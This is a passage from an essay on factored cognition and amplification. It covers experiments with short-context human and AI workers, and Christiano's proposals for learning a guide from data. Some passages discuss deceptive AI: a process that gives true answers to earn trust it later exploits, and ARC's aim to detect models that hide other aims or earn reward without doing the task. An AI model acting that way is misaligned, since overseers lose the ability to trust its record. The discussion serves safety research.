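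This is good evidence that words and examples teach different things, but not strong evidence against giving a team written instructions. The students could already get the right answer slowly by following rules, and slowness is acceptable in a tree with a great many workers. Examples matter more where nobody can state the rule, as with AlphaZero's concepts, or where there are too many exceptions to describe. Biederman and Shiffrar similarly suggested a picture album of the rarest chicks, so that trainees could compare types they might otherwise wait years to see.

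An album, like a text, can be copied for every worker. But Kellman's students kept what they had learned from one exercise to the next, and a short-context worker would have to start the album again with each new task. Fifteen minutes might be long enough to compare a chick with a few dozen pictures. In chess, only a person or trained system that already recognised the position on the board could choose a few dozen relevant positions for the worker to look at.

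## Experiments that divide work among short-context workers

Researchers have tried dividing real work, at first among people and more recently among AI models. The workers' prior knowledge matters a great deal in interpreting each experiment. If every member of a team already knows the relevant patterns, the team's success doesn't show that people or models without that knowledge could do the same.

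### Ten minutes each

Ought's early trials were small. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who headed the organisation, confirmed that the participants knew the research background, including how amplification works and what problem it is meant to solve. He planned to run longer experiments with contractors instead of volunteers. People who know the theory probably ask better subquestions than newcomers would, so success in these trials would have been only weak evidence about ordinary workers.

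In Ought's relay programming experiment, programmers worked on puzzles that combine mathematics and coding. Each programmer had ten minutes, then left notes for the next one to continue from. Because the work forms a chain rather than a tree, nobody has to split the puzzle, and every programmer can see all of it. Some puzzles were too hard to solve in ten-minute turns, and programmers spent some of the later turns tidying the notes and listing clear next steps.

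A simple calculation shows why handovers are so costly. Suppose each programmer's notes take one minute to read. The second programmer has nine minutes left for the puzzle, the third has eight, and the eleventh has none. The relay gets

10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55

minutes of work on the puzzle, however many people join it. If someone keeps the notes short enough to read in three minutes, everyone after the first programmer has seven minutes and the relay can go on indefinitely. But whoever shortens the notes has to judge which details will matter later, and may cut the failed attempt that contained the vital clue.

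John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took the relay results as evidence against factored cognition in general. He argues that human organisations have trouble dividing up hard problems, and that HCH and similar schemes would have the same trouble because their workers imitate humans. Some causes of that trouble, such as the loss of information in handovers, would probably carry over, but competition for budgets and promotions might not, since the workers would be copies of one person working on one question.

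Defenders of factored cognition reply that they never expected a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks. Ought had talked about much larger trees, with machine learning to automate some of the decomposition or store strategies for reuse. It also chose hard tests on purpose, because success would have helped make a case for safe AI, whereas failure would not have shown that factored cognition can't work. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the relay as a refutation, but it leaves the hypothesis very difficult to test with people, because nobody could hire enough of them.

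The programmers in the relay brought their knowledge of programming to every turn but lacked the previous person's train of thought. That differs slightly from lacking a pattern library, so the result is most relevant to the kind of idea Sriraman's mathematician described, which makes sense only to someone who has been working on the problem for weeks.

### A million steps without an error

AI models make large numbers of workers affordable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave more than a million tiny tasks to a language model. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20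 disks. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

In MAKER, each worker makes a single move:

1. The worker receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because both tend to be signs of confused reasoning.
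4. Other workers answer the same question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes to the next worker.

If a worker is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a worker makes one mistake in a thousand moves, a team that doesn't vote has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without an error. With k = 2, the chance that every move is right is about 35 per cent, and with k = 3 it is about 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the system finished without an error. One move took 18 votes because the model kept making similar mistakes on it.

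Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every worker's instructions. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. This is a standard procedure for the puzzle, and the one models most often produce when they aren't given a strategy. They deliberately separated insight, or coming up with a plan, from execution, and tested only execution.

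A person who had never seen the puzzle could follow these instructions, much as a beginner could carry out one test in a discrimination net. MAKER is therefore good evidence that workers who need almost no knowledge can reliably carry out a very long procedure, but it provides no evidence that they could have found the procedure.

Voting can also reject a rare insight, such as the bishop capture in de Groot's position A, because it helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. If each worker has a 20 per cent chance of proposing the capture, and otherwise proposes the same routine move, the formula with k = 3 gives the capture a 1.5 per cent chance of winning. A larger k would lower that chance further.

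In a smaller experiment, the workers also had to work out how to break the problem down. Some proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, while others voted on the proposals. The system scored 100 per cent on products of two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent on six-digit ones, better than a single call to the same model. This comes closer to factored cognition, because nobody wrote out the steps in advance. But a language model's training data contains many examples of long multiplication, so the model had probably already learned good ways to divide the problem. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly break down into such small steps.

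### When a team of models helps

Most practical tasks come without a known procedure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total reasoning budget, so the messages within a team left less of that budget for the task itself.

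The largest gains came on Finance Agent, which tests agents on the work of a junior financial analyst, and the largest losses on PlanCraft, where agents plan how to make objects in the video game Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Finance Agent | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Workers with a coordinator | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Workers who debate as equals | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| A coordinator and some direct contact between workers | 60.4% | 34.6% |

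Teams whose members worked separately and didn't communicate did worst on PlanCraft, at 17.0 per cent. Across all tasks and types of team, working in a team made almost no difference on average.

Records of the agents' work help explain the contrast. In one financial task, one worker looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third worker did anything necessary.

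Kim and colleagues also argue that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The effect of the single agent's success rate is hard to separate from the effect of task type, because single agents scored below that level on Finance Agent and above it on PlanCraft. The limit can't be strict, because on a set of office tasks single agents scored 62.9 per cent and debating teams scored 66.4. The statistical evidence for the limit weakens when the analysis allows for there being only six sets of tasks.

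Larger teams need far more discussion. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns, T, that a team of n agents takes as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents this gives about 157 turns, while the single agents averaged 7.2. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), whose title refers to a classic book on why adding programmers can delay a software project, also found that efficiency doesn't rise linearly with the number of agents. It suggests that structured coordination can limit communication overhead. HCH avoids some of this overhead because its workers talk only to those directly above and below them, but they still have to compress what they know into questions and answers.

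Kim and colleagues usually gave all the agents in a team the same model with different instructions, so they did not test ignorant workers. The closest they came was mixing stronger and weaker models on a web research task. Among teams with a coordinator, those with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than those with weak workers and a strong coordinator, for all three companies' models. This is a bad sign for any plan in which one expert directs many beginners. But a weak model is worse at almost everything, while a beginner at chess may be an excellent reasoner who lacks only knowledge of the game. The result also comes from a single set of tasks, and one team with a weak coordinator beat a team made up entirely of strong models, which suggests that the scores depend on quirks of particular models.

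### Models that call themselves

Some newer systems let the model decide how to divide the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it directly to the model. At first, the model is given only a few facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes programs that open parts of the text, pass them to other model calls and store the answers. This resembles Ought's pointers. A program can create subtasks in a loop, so their number can be very large.

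In one test, GPT-5 had to sort a long list of questions by type and find all the pairs that met some condition. It scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 43.9 when it could write programs but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls, and 76.0 with three. Most of the calls went to GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. Deciding whether a question asks for a place or a number is a small judgement that almost anyone can make, so this task suits short-context workers well.

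Delegation mattered much less in a test that required finding information among a thousand documents. GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents didn't fit into its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. When it could use programs but not call other models, it scored 88.0, and allowing one level of calls raised the score only to 91.3. Most of the gain came from being able to search the text without reading all of it.

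Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on problems made up of many connected subproblems. The last row of the table shows their results after they added hints on how to break the problems down.

| Method | Mathematics | Chess | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.0% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Model divides the work | 5.6% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| Model divides the work, with hints | 32.0% | 99.0% | 65.6% |

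On the mathematics problems, the model did much worse when it divided the problems in its own way than when it worked alone. With hints on how to divide them, it scored only six points higher than when it worked alone, so the hints mostly made up for the loss caused by its own way of dividing the problems. Every call had the same mathematical knowledge, so good decomposition evidently required something else that the model didn't reliably supply by itself.

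The high chess scores don't show that factoring can divide a master's intuition among a team, because the model could run programs. Zhang and colleagues report that it used the programming environment to do better than the model alone. A program can follow the rules of chess and search through positions without recognising anything.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn how to divide problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, and the small model's scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. Including examples of good decompositions in the instructions also helped, even when the examples came from a different kind of task. Both results fit the idea that knowing which subquestion to ask is a learned form of recognition. The training put that knowledge into a single model, which then directed the other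 calls.

Two later papers define the isolation between calls more exactly. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a call pauses the current task and opens a fresh context for a subproblem. When the subproblem is finished, the system deletes its working and passes back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a function Π to describe what the model can see. If x is everything the system has written so far, the model reads only Π(x), and

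Π(Π(x)) = Π(x),

which means that applying the rule again to the visible part reveals nothing more.

Ought's workspaces were isolated in almost the same way as the contexts in a recursive model. But a recursive model uses the same trained network in every context, so these systems show what a team can do when every worker has the same learned patterns. In mathematics, they started poorly when nobody told them how to divide the work.

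### A research team for mathematics

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system of the same name, which divides the work of a research project among AI agents. A mathematician talks to a project coordinator, which delegates goals to other coordinators. These can pass tasks to specialised agents that search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs. The coordinators and agents all use standard Gemini models, without special training.

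Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with a version of the moving sofa problem. What is the largest area that a flat shape can have if it must slide round right-angled corners to both the left and the right? The mathematician wanted to prove an upper limit on the area, and the coordinator proposed a research question and goals, which the mathematician revised before approving them. The work then had three parts:

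- One group of agents looked for papers with methods that had produced earlier upper limits.
- A second designed a way to calculate a limit, tried to prove that the method was rigorous and wrote the program.
- A third waited for the program and then ran the search on many machines at once.

These agents are far less isolated than Ought's workers. They share files, send messages and record failed attempts, so a new agent can learn why an earlier approach didn't work, which addresses part of the relay programmers' problem. The person using the system also contributes a great deal by choosing the question, redirecting the work and helping when the agents get stuck. Zheng and colleagues report that the system helped mathematicians in early tests solve open problems and find new research directions. This is encouraging for mathematicians who want assistants, but both the person and the models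 already knew a lot of mathematics.

The co-mathematician also scored 48 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Zheng and colleagues described this as the highest score of any AI system evaluated by May 2026.

That score alone doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed. A team can do well because its models are good at mathematics, and a better model working alone might beat it for the same reason. Measuring what the division of labour adds would require comparing the same model working alone and in a team, with the same amount of computation.

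### What a test of ignorant workers would need

Such a comparison still wouldn't settle whether workers can do without a pattern library, because the model would have the library in both conditions. Testing that directly requires workers who can reason and follow instructions but haven't learned the patterns of the field.

An experiment with people could recruit careful reasoners who know the rules of chess but have hardly played. This is harder with language models because their training data contains a great deal of chess, and removing it would mean training a new model. Researchers could instead invent a game after the model's training has finished. They could train a separate network until it played the game well, which would show that the game had patterns worth learning. They could then give language models the rules and see how close a large tree of them came to the trained network's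 play.

The researchers would also have to control who writes the instructions. If an expert player decides how the workers should divide each position, the expert's library may contribute most to the team's play, as the given strategy did in MAKER. One group of workers should devise its own method from the rules, while another uses a guide written by an expert. A third group could ask the trained network for advice during play. Comparing the groups would help to show whether the team had replaced the library, used a written version of it or relied on a network that still had it.

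The game would need to be too complex to solve by checking every possibility. Otherwise the workers could win that way, as the team in the house-number puzzle did, and the result would reveal little about expert intuition.

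## Keeping the library in one trained model and checking what it says

Cards, rule books and picture albums record what someone has already learned from many cases. When the learning itself takes a very large number of examples, the obvious plan is to train one model on all of them and let the workers consult it. The Google DeepMind chess network shows that a model can hold such a library of patterns. A beginner who can ask it about any position doesn't have to learn the patterns himself, but he needs a reason to believe the answers.

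### What distillation can store

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) would also leave the library in one model, but the model would learn it from the workers. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works* explains that each new model learns roughly the judgements a person would give with a little more time to think.

For some subjects, more time to think is enough to build a library of patterns. AlphaGo Zero started with no library and built one using only the rules of Go and its own search. A model trained by distillation can therefore hold patterns that nobody ever put into words, as long as the answers it learns from reflect them.

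Chick sexing is different because the knowledge has to come from observing chicks. A thousand people who have never seen a newly hatched chick could think for a year without discovering that the bead bulges in males. Their tree would return guesses, and a model trained on its answers would learn to make the same guesses faster.

Distillation stores a pattern only if the tree found it, even when thought alone could have found it. If every worker overlooks the bishop capture in de Groot's position A, the model learns to miss it too. A model can improve slightly on its teachers by smoothing out their inconsistencies, as Goldberg's formulas did with the clinicians, but like voting, this doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake.

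A library of patterns about chicks or river floods therefore needs a model that learns directly from the data. Nobody has approved the steps such a model takes to reach its answers, which is what factored cognition was meant to avoid.

### Trusting an intuition because it works

When a model proposes a theorem with a proof, it doesn't matter where the idea came from, because short-context workers can each check a line, or a program can check the whole proof. Similarly, the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating AI safety research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. It suggests doing a huge amount of that research to help automate the conceptual work, which is harder to judge.

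Many intuitions come with nothing to check. For example, a model might favour one transit design because it resembles systems that did well over ten years, but the city has to choose now, before it can see how the design performs.

In March 2019, Dai argued again, as he had in the discussion of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, that overseers who fully understand a model are in effect programming it by hand. He added that this method is unlikely to compete with ordinary machine learning.

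Christiano replied that a reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". His example was linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing a formula by hand, and the result probably contains nothing that its user doesn't also know. The user can rely on its past accuracy. The user has to do more only when an intuition reflects further facts that past accuracy can't confirm. If a theorem prover's hunches have matched every proof so far but also imply things that nobody can verify, past success is no longer enough by itself.

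Probability makes the difficulty precise. Compare two hypotheses about the theorem prover:

- H₁: its claims are true.
- H₂: its claims are true only where someone can check them.

Both predict a perfect record on the checkable claims, so by Bayes' rule

P(H₁ | record) / P(H₂ | record) = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

Ten thousand correct theorems rule out that the prover is guessing, but they don't change the odds between H₁ and H₂. Christiano accepted this, but thought an overseer could still trust the prover if H₁ was more plausible than H₂ to start with, and H₁ is simpler.

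Dai objected that H₂ might keep a probability of almost 50 per cent, which is too high for a scheme that depends on many such judgements. Even if each process has a 90 per cent chance of deserving trust, the chance that all ten do in a scheme that relies on ten separate processes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from. He added that H₂ would probably not be catastrophic unless the process was trying to steer events, for example by giving true answers to earn trust that it would later exploit. He agreed that this case is hard. A process with such a plan would also give true answers at first, so a good record is no evidence against the plan.

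A track record can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes below x with a function called the logarithmic integral. For a million it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498, and it has been too high in every case anyone has calculated. Yet in 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often. The smallest numbers where this is known to happen are near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, far beyond the range where anyone can count primes.

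Kahneman and Klein's conditions support the same conclusion, since a model trained on checkable claims has had feedback only on those. An overseer can get a little evidence about the other claims by collecting ones that nobody could check when the model made them but that people settled later. If the model does as well on these as on the checkable claims, H₂ becomes less likely. This won't help with questions that are never settled, or with those where a mistake does harm before anyone finds it.

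### Ascription universality

For the harder cases, Christiano proposes that the overseers should know everything relevant that the model knows. *Ascription universality* is his attempt to define this. Ascribing a belief to a computation means interpreting the computation as having that belief. For example, *Towards formalizing universality* describes a part of a program that optimises how data is laid out in memory. One could ascribe to that part beliefs about how the data will be used.

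A question-answering system is ascription universal if its answers are at least as well informed as any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to a computation somewhat simpler than the system. This means roughly that an observer who saw both the answers and the beliefs would rely on the answers. If the system estimates a quantity at 10 and the beliefs ascribed to the computation put it at 20, the observer should expect about 10.

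The most important case is a computation that searches for a program that works well on past data and then runs it on new inputs, which is roughly what training a network does. The overseers would have to work out everything that the program's learned patterns imply about the new inputs. *Towards formalizing universality* also gives the example of a program that makes predictions about a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but none of it refers to people explicitly. A universal system would have to work out what the simulated atoms imply about Alice and Bob.

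Nobody has shown that HCH or any other tree is universal, and Christiano presented the definition as preliminary. The definition depends on who the observer is, because someone who knows chemistry won't defer to a system without that knowledge. It also sets a high standard for workers who lack a pattern library, since they would have to recover whatever a trained library implies.

### Learning a guide instead of a network

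In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed another way for short-context workers to benefit from large amounts of data. A computer searches for a written guide, Z, that helps people make good predictions, and people then use it.

The proposal starts with a set of past cases, D, each consisting of a question x and its known answer y. There is also a set of new questions, D*, which may differ from the old ones in important ways. If D is small, a person can study all of it and then answer the new questions. If D* is too large for that person to finish, he can answer a random sample, and a model can learn to imitate him on the rest. The guide becomes necessary when D contains billions of cases and the person has time to read only a few pages. The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

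1. The computer proposes a guide, which might contain rules for forecasting, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities.
2. People judge how plausible the guide is on its face. This gives Prior(Z).
3. For a sample of past cases, people judge how probable the known answer would be if everything in the guide were true.
4. A model, f, learns to predict these judgements, so that nobody has to make billions of them.
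5. The computer looks for the guide with the highest score, updating f as the guide changes.
6. People use the winning guide, Z*, to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to answer the rest as they would.

The score of a guide is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the past cases. A guide therefore does well if people find it believable and if it would have led them to expect what actually happened.

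Each worker needs to judge only one case at a time because the formula adds up the judgments. A forecaster who learns from experience has to remember earlier cases and notice what they have in common, but here the worker sees the guide and one question, estimates how likely an answer is, and doesn't need to remember the case afterward. The sum shows which guide fits the whole collection.

The score also penalizes the double counting that caused the team of chess players who each learned 500 patterns to fail. A guide that treated two overlapping patterns as separate evidence would make its readers overconfident whenever both were on the board, and its score would fall. Because the search scores the guide as a whole, it can find weights that work together.

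A commenter asked what would stop f itself from storing facts about the data, which would make the guide, Z, largely unnecessary. Christiano answered that f learns only to predict what a person would say given Z. It is not rewarded for being right about the world, so useful facts have to go into Z.

### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, called a simplified version of it imitative generalisation. In her example, the workers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and they need to label new photographs in which some huskies are on grass.

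An ordinary network trained on the first collection may learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the old photographs as well as the correct rule does, but it fails on photographs taken on grass. People would find it absurd even if they had never heard of huskies.

To see how the score uses that judgement, suppose there are 1,000 old photographs. One guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another says to look for white in the lower half. Suppose that each guide leads workers to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every photograph. Before seeing any data, the workers give the wolf guide one chance in a thousand of being right and the snow guide one in ten million. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

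| Guide | log Prior(Z) | Sum over photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −105.4 | −112.3 |
| White in the lower half | −16.1 | −105.4 | −121.5 |

The wolf guide wins. Workers then use it to label a sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a network learns from their labels.

The workers' good sense has less influence than this suggests. If the snow guide gave each correct label on the old photographs a probability of 0.91, its total would rise to −110.4 and it would win. With a thousand photographs, one percentage point of accuracy outweighs a ten-thousandfold difference in plausibility, and real collections are far larger. A guide that described huskies and also noted that the dogs in the first collection were photographed on snow could still beat both. Workers could use that fact for the old pictures and ignore it for the new ones. But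 the search has to find this guide, and someone has to think of separating facts about huskies from facts about the photographs.

The last step still uses a neural network, so a reader asked whether the network's odd behavior would return there. Christiano replied that the network is now learning from a random sample of the questions it will answer, which networks do well. They go wrong much more often when new cases differ from the training cases.

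Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, wasn't fully reassured. Suppose people label 1,000 photographs to train a network, which then labels 10,000 more. If the network gives a disastrous answer at random once in every 10,000 cases, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none during training and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution. Mislabelling a husky is harmless, but in other settings a single wrong answer can do a lot of damage.

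### How big the guide has to be

Christiano saw two main problems from the start. Finding a good guide might be so much harder than training a network on the same data that nobody would bother to look for one. And a person with a few pages of background might predict less well than one who had spent years practising on the data.

That second problem is the difference between reading a guide and having a pattern library. Barnes noted that a description of each breed may work less well than the unconscious recognition people acquire from examples, and suggested adding diagrams. But the page on sexing chicks had sketches, and its readers were still much less accurate than professionals.

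Without a guide, workers would have to consult the data themselves, which would take far too many of them. If a worker can compare a new chick with 100 pictures in fifteen minutes, comparing it with a million takes 10,000 workers, and the next chick needs another 10,000. Making a guide does most of this work once, and workers can use the result for every later question.

To get beyond a few pages, Christiano suggested that Z could be a whole library of books that no worker reads in full. Two AI systems could debate what the library implies about a case, citing short passages for a person to judge. Z could even be trillions of words long and exist only as the output of another model, which would produce the word at any position on request. He doubted that plain text of this kind would work. He preferred a tree in which each complex idea unpacks into slightly simpler ones, until a person can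 read the result.

But a person also has to judge how plausible the guide is, and that is difficult if he can read only small parts of it. Suppose the guide makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Real claims aren't independent, and the connections between them can matter more than the claims themselves. Here are three that might appear on different pages:

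- Huskies are heavier than collies.
- Collies are heavier than boxers.
- Boxers are heavier than huskies.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. Workers who each see only two claims would approve every pair, even though the guide contradicts itself. In this case a debater could expose the contradiction by citing all three. A guide the size of a library might contain contradictions that involve thousands of claims and have no short explanation, and it isn't clear how a person who sees a few claims at a time could judge such a guide.

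#### Christiano's second thoughts

Christiano was excited about the idea when he published it, but said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it would work. His later replies to a reader, Jon Crescent, are more cautious. Crescent asked whether the plan assumed that people could compress the lessons of the data into a small core, as the laws of physics do for the movements of the planets.

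Christiano thought it was fair to assume some compression, because a trained network's weights (its learned numbers) are already a compressed record of what it learned. The guide only has to compete with the network, so he expected it to be about the same size as the weights. But he also wrote that "this seems really hard" and that he might only have restated the original problem. To compete with the network, the guide might have to look a lot like the weights.

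Christiano was initially considering someone with plenty of time to study a guide of that size. A person who looked at one of the chess network's learned numbers every second, day and night, would need about eight and a half years to see them all. Christiano expected that once the method worked for people with plenty of time, it would be straightforward to adapt it for people with little. This looks optimistic, given that relay programmers had trouble handing over even a short puzzle.

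### Reading patterns out of a trained model

If a good guide would resemble a network's weights anyway, people could start from the network and work out what its parts do. In one version of Barnes's proposal, the guide is a neural network with written labels, such as one marking a unit as a dog-ear detector. Workers could use the parts they can't describe, such as edge detection, and reason about the rest.

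The labels have to be right, and accuracy on the old photographs doesn't guarantee that. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would still classify those photographs well. But a worker who saw that white ground could set it off even when ears, tail and fur contributed nothing would reject the label as implausible. Workers can therefore check what the network has learned by judging whether its labels are plausible.

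Barnes compared this with microscope AI, a proposal in which people study what a trained model has learned and use the knowledge themselves, without letting the model make decisions. The grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero did something similar on a small scale.

How much researchers can learn from a model's internal workings today depends on the model and the question. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another finds that its last digit is 5. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers had found a pattern that the model used but did not report, much as Gobet and Simon did with chess masters' chunks.

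The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and a short prompt could take hours to analyze. The signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero are also partial evidence, and neither finding comes close to a full listing of a model's library.

ARC, the Alignment Research Center that Christiano founded, hopes to take a more systematic approach by describing the algorithms inside a model while it trains. Such a description could reveal a model that behaves well only to hide other aims, or one that earns its reward without doing the task, and developers could then train against these faults. An optional part of the plan is a tool that would determine whether an output looks good "for the right reasons", which a track record can't show. ARC says all of this depends on several ingredients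 working as hoped, including a way to handle the messy inputs that real models receive.

Nobody seems to have run a full test of imitative generalisation that combines people judging how plausible guides are, a search for the best guide, and predictions on a new kind of case. Automatic revision of skill files is fairly close to the search, since it improves a text based on how well its readers do. But people don't judge whether the text is believable, and the readers are models that already have a large pattern library.

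Colas and colleagues (2026), in *Language and Experience*, tested a related idea with people and models learning to play ten video games. Guidance in words helped both learn faster, because they took fewer risks and made key discoveries sooner. Knowledge could also build up over generations of players and pass between people and models. This is good evidence that a text can carry useful lessons from someone else's experience. But the learners also played the games themselves, so they could find out what the advice meant by trying it, while a worker in Christiano's scheme would have only the guide and a single case.
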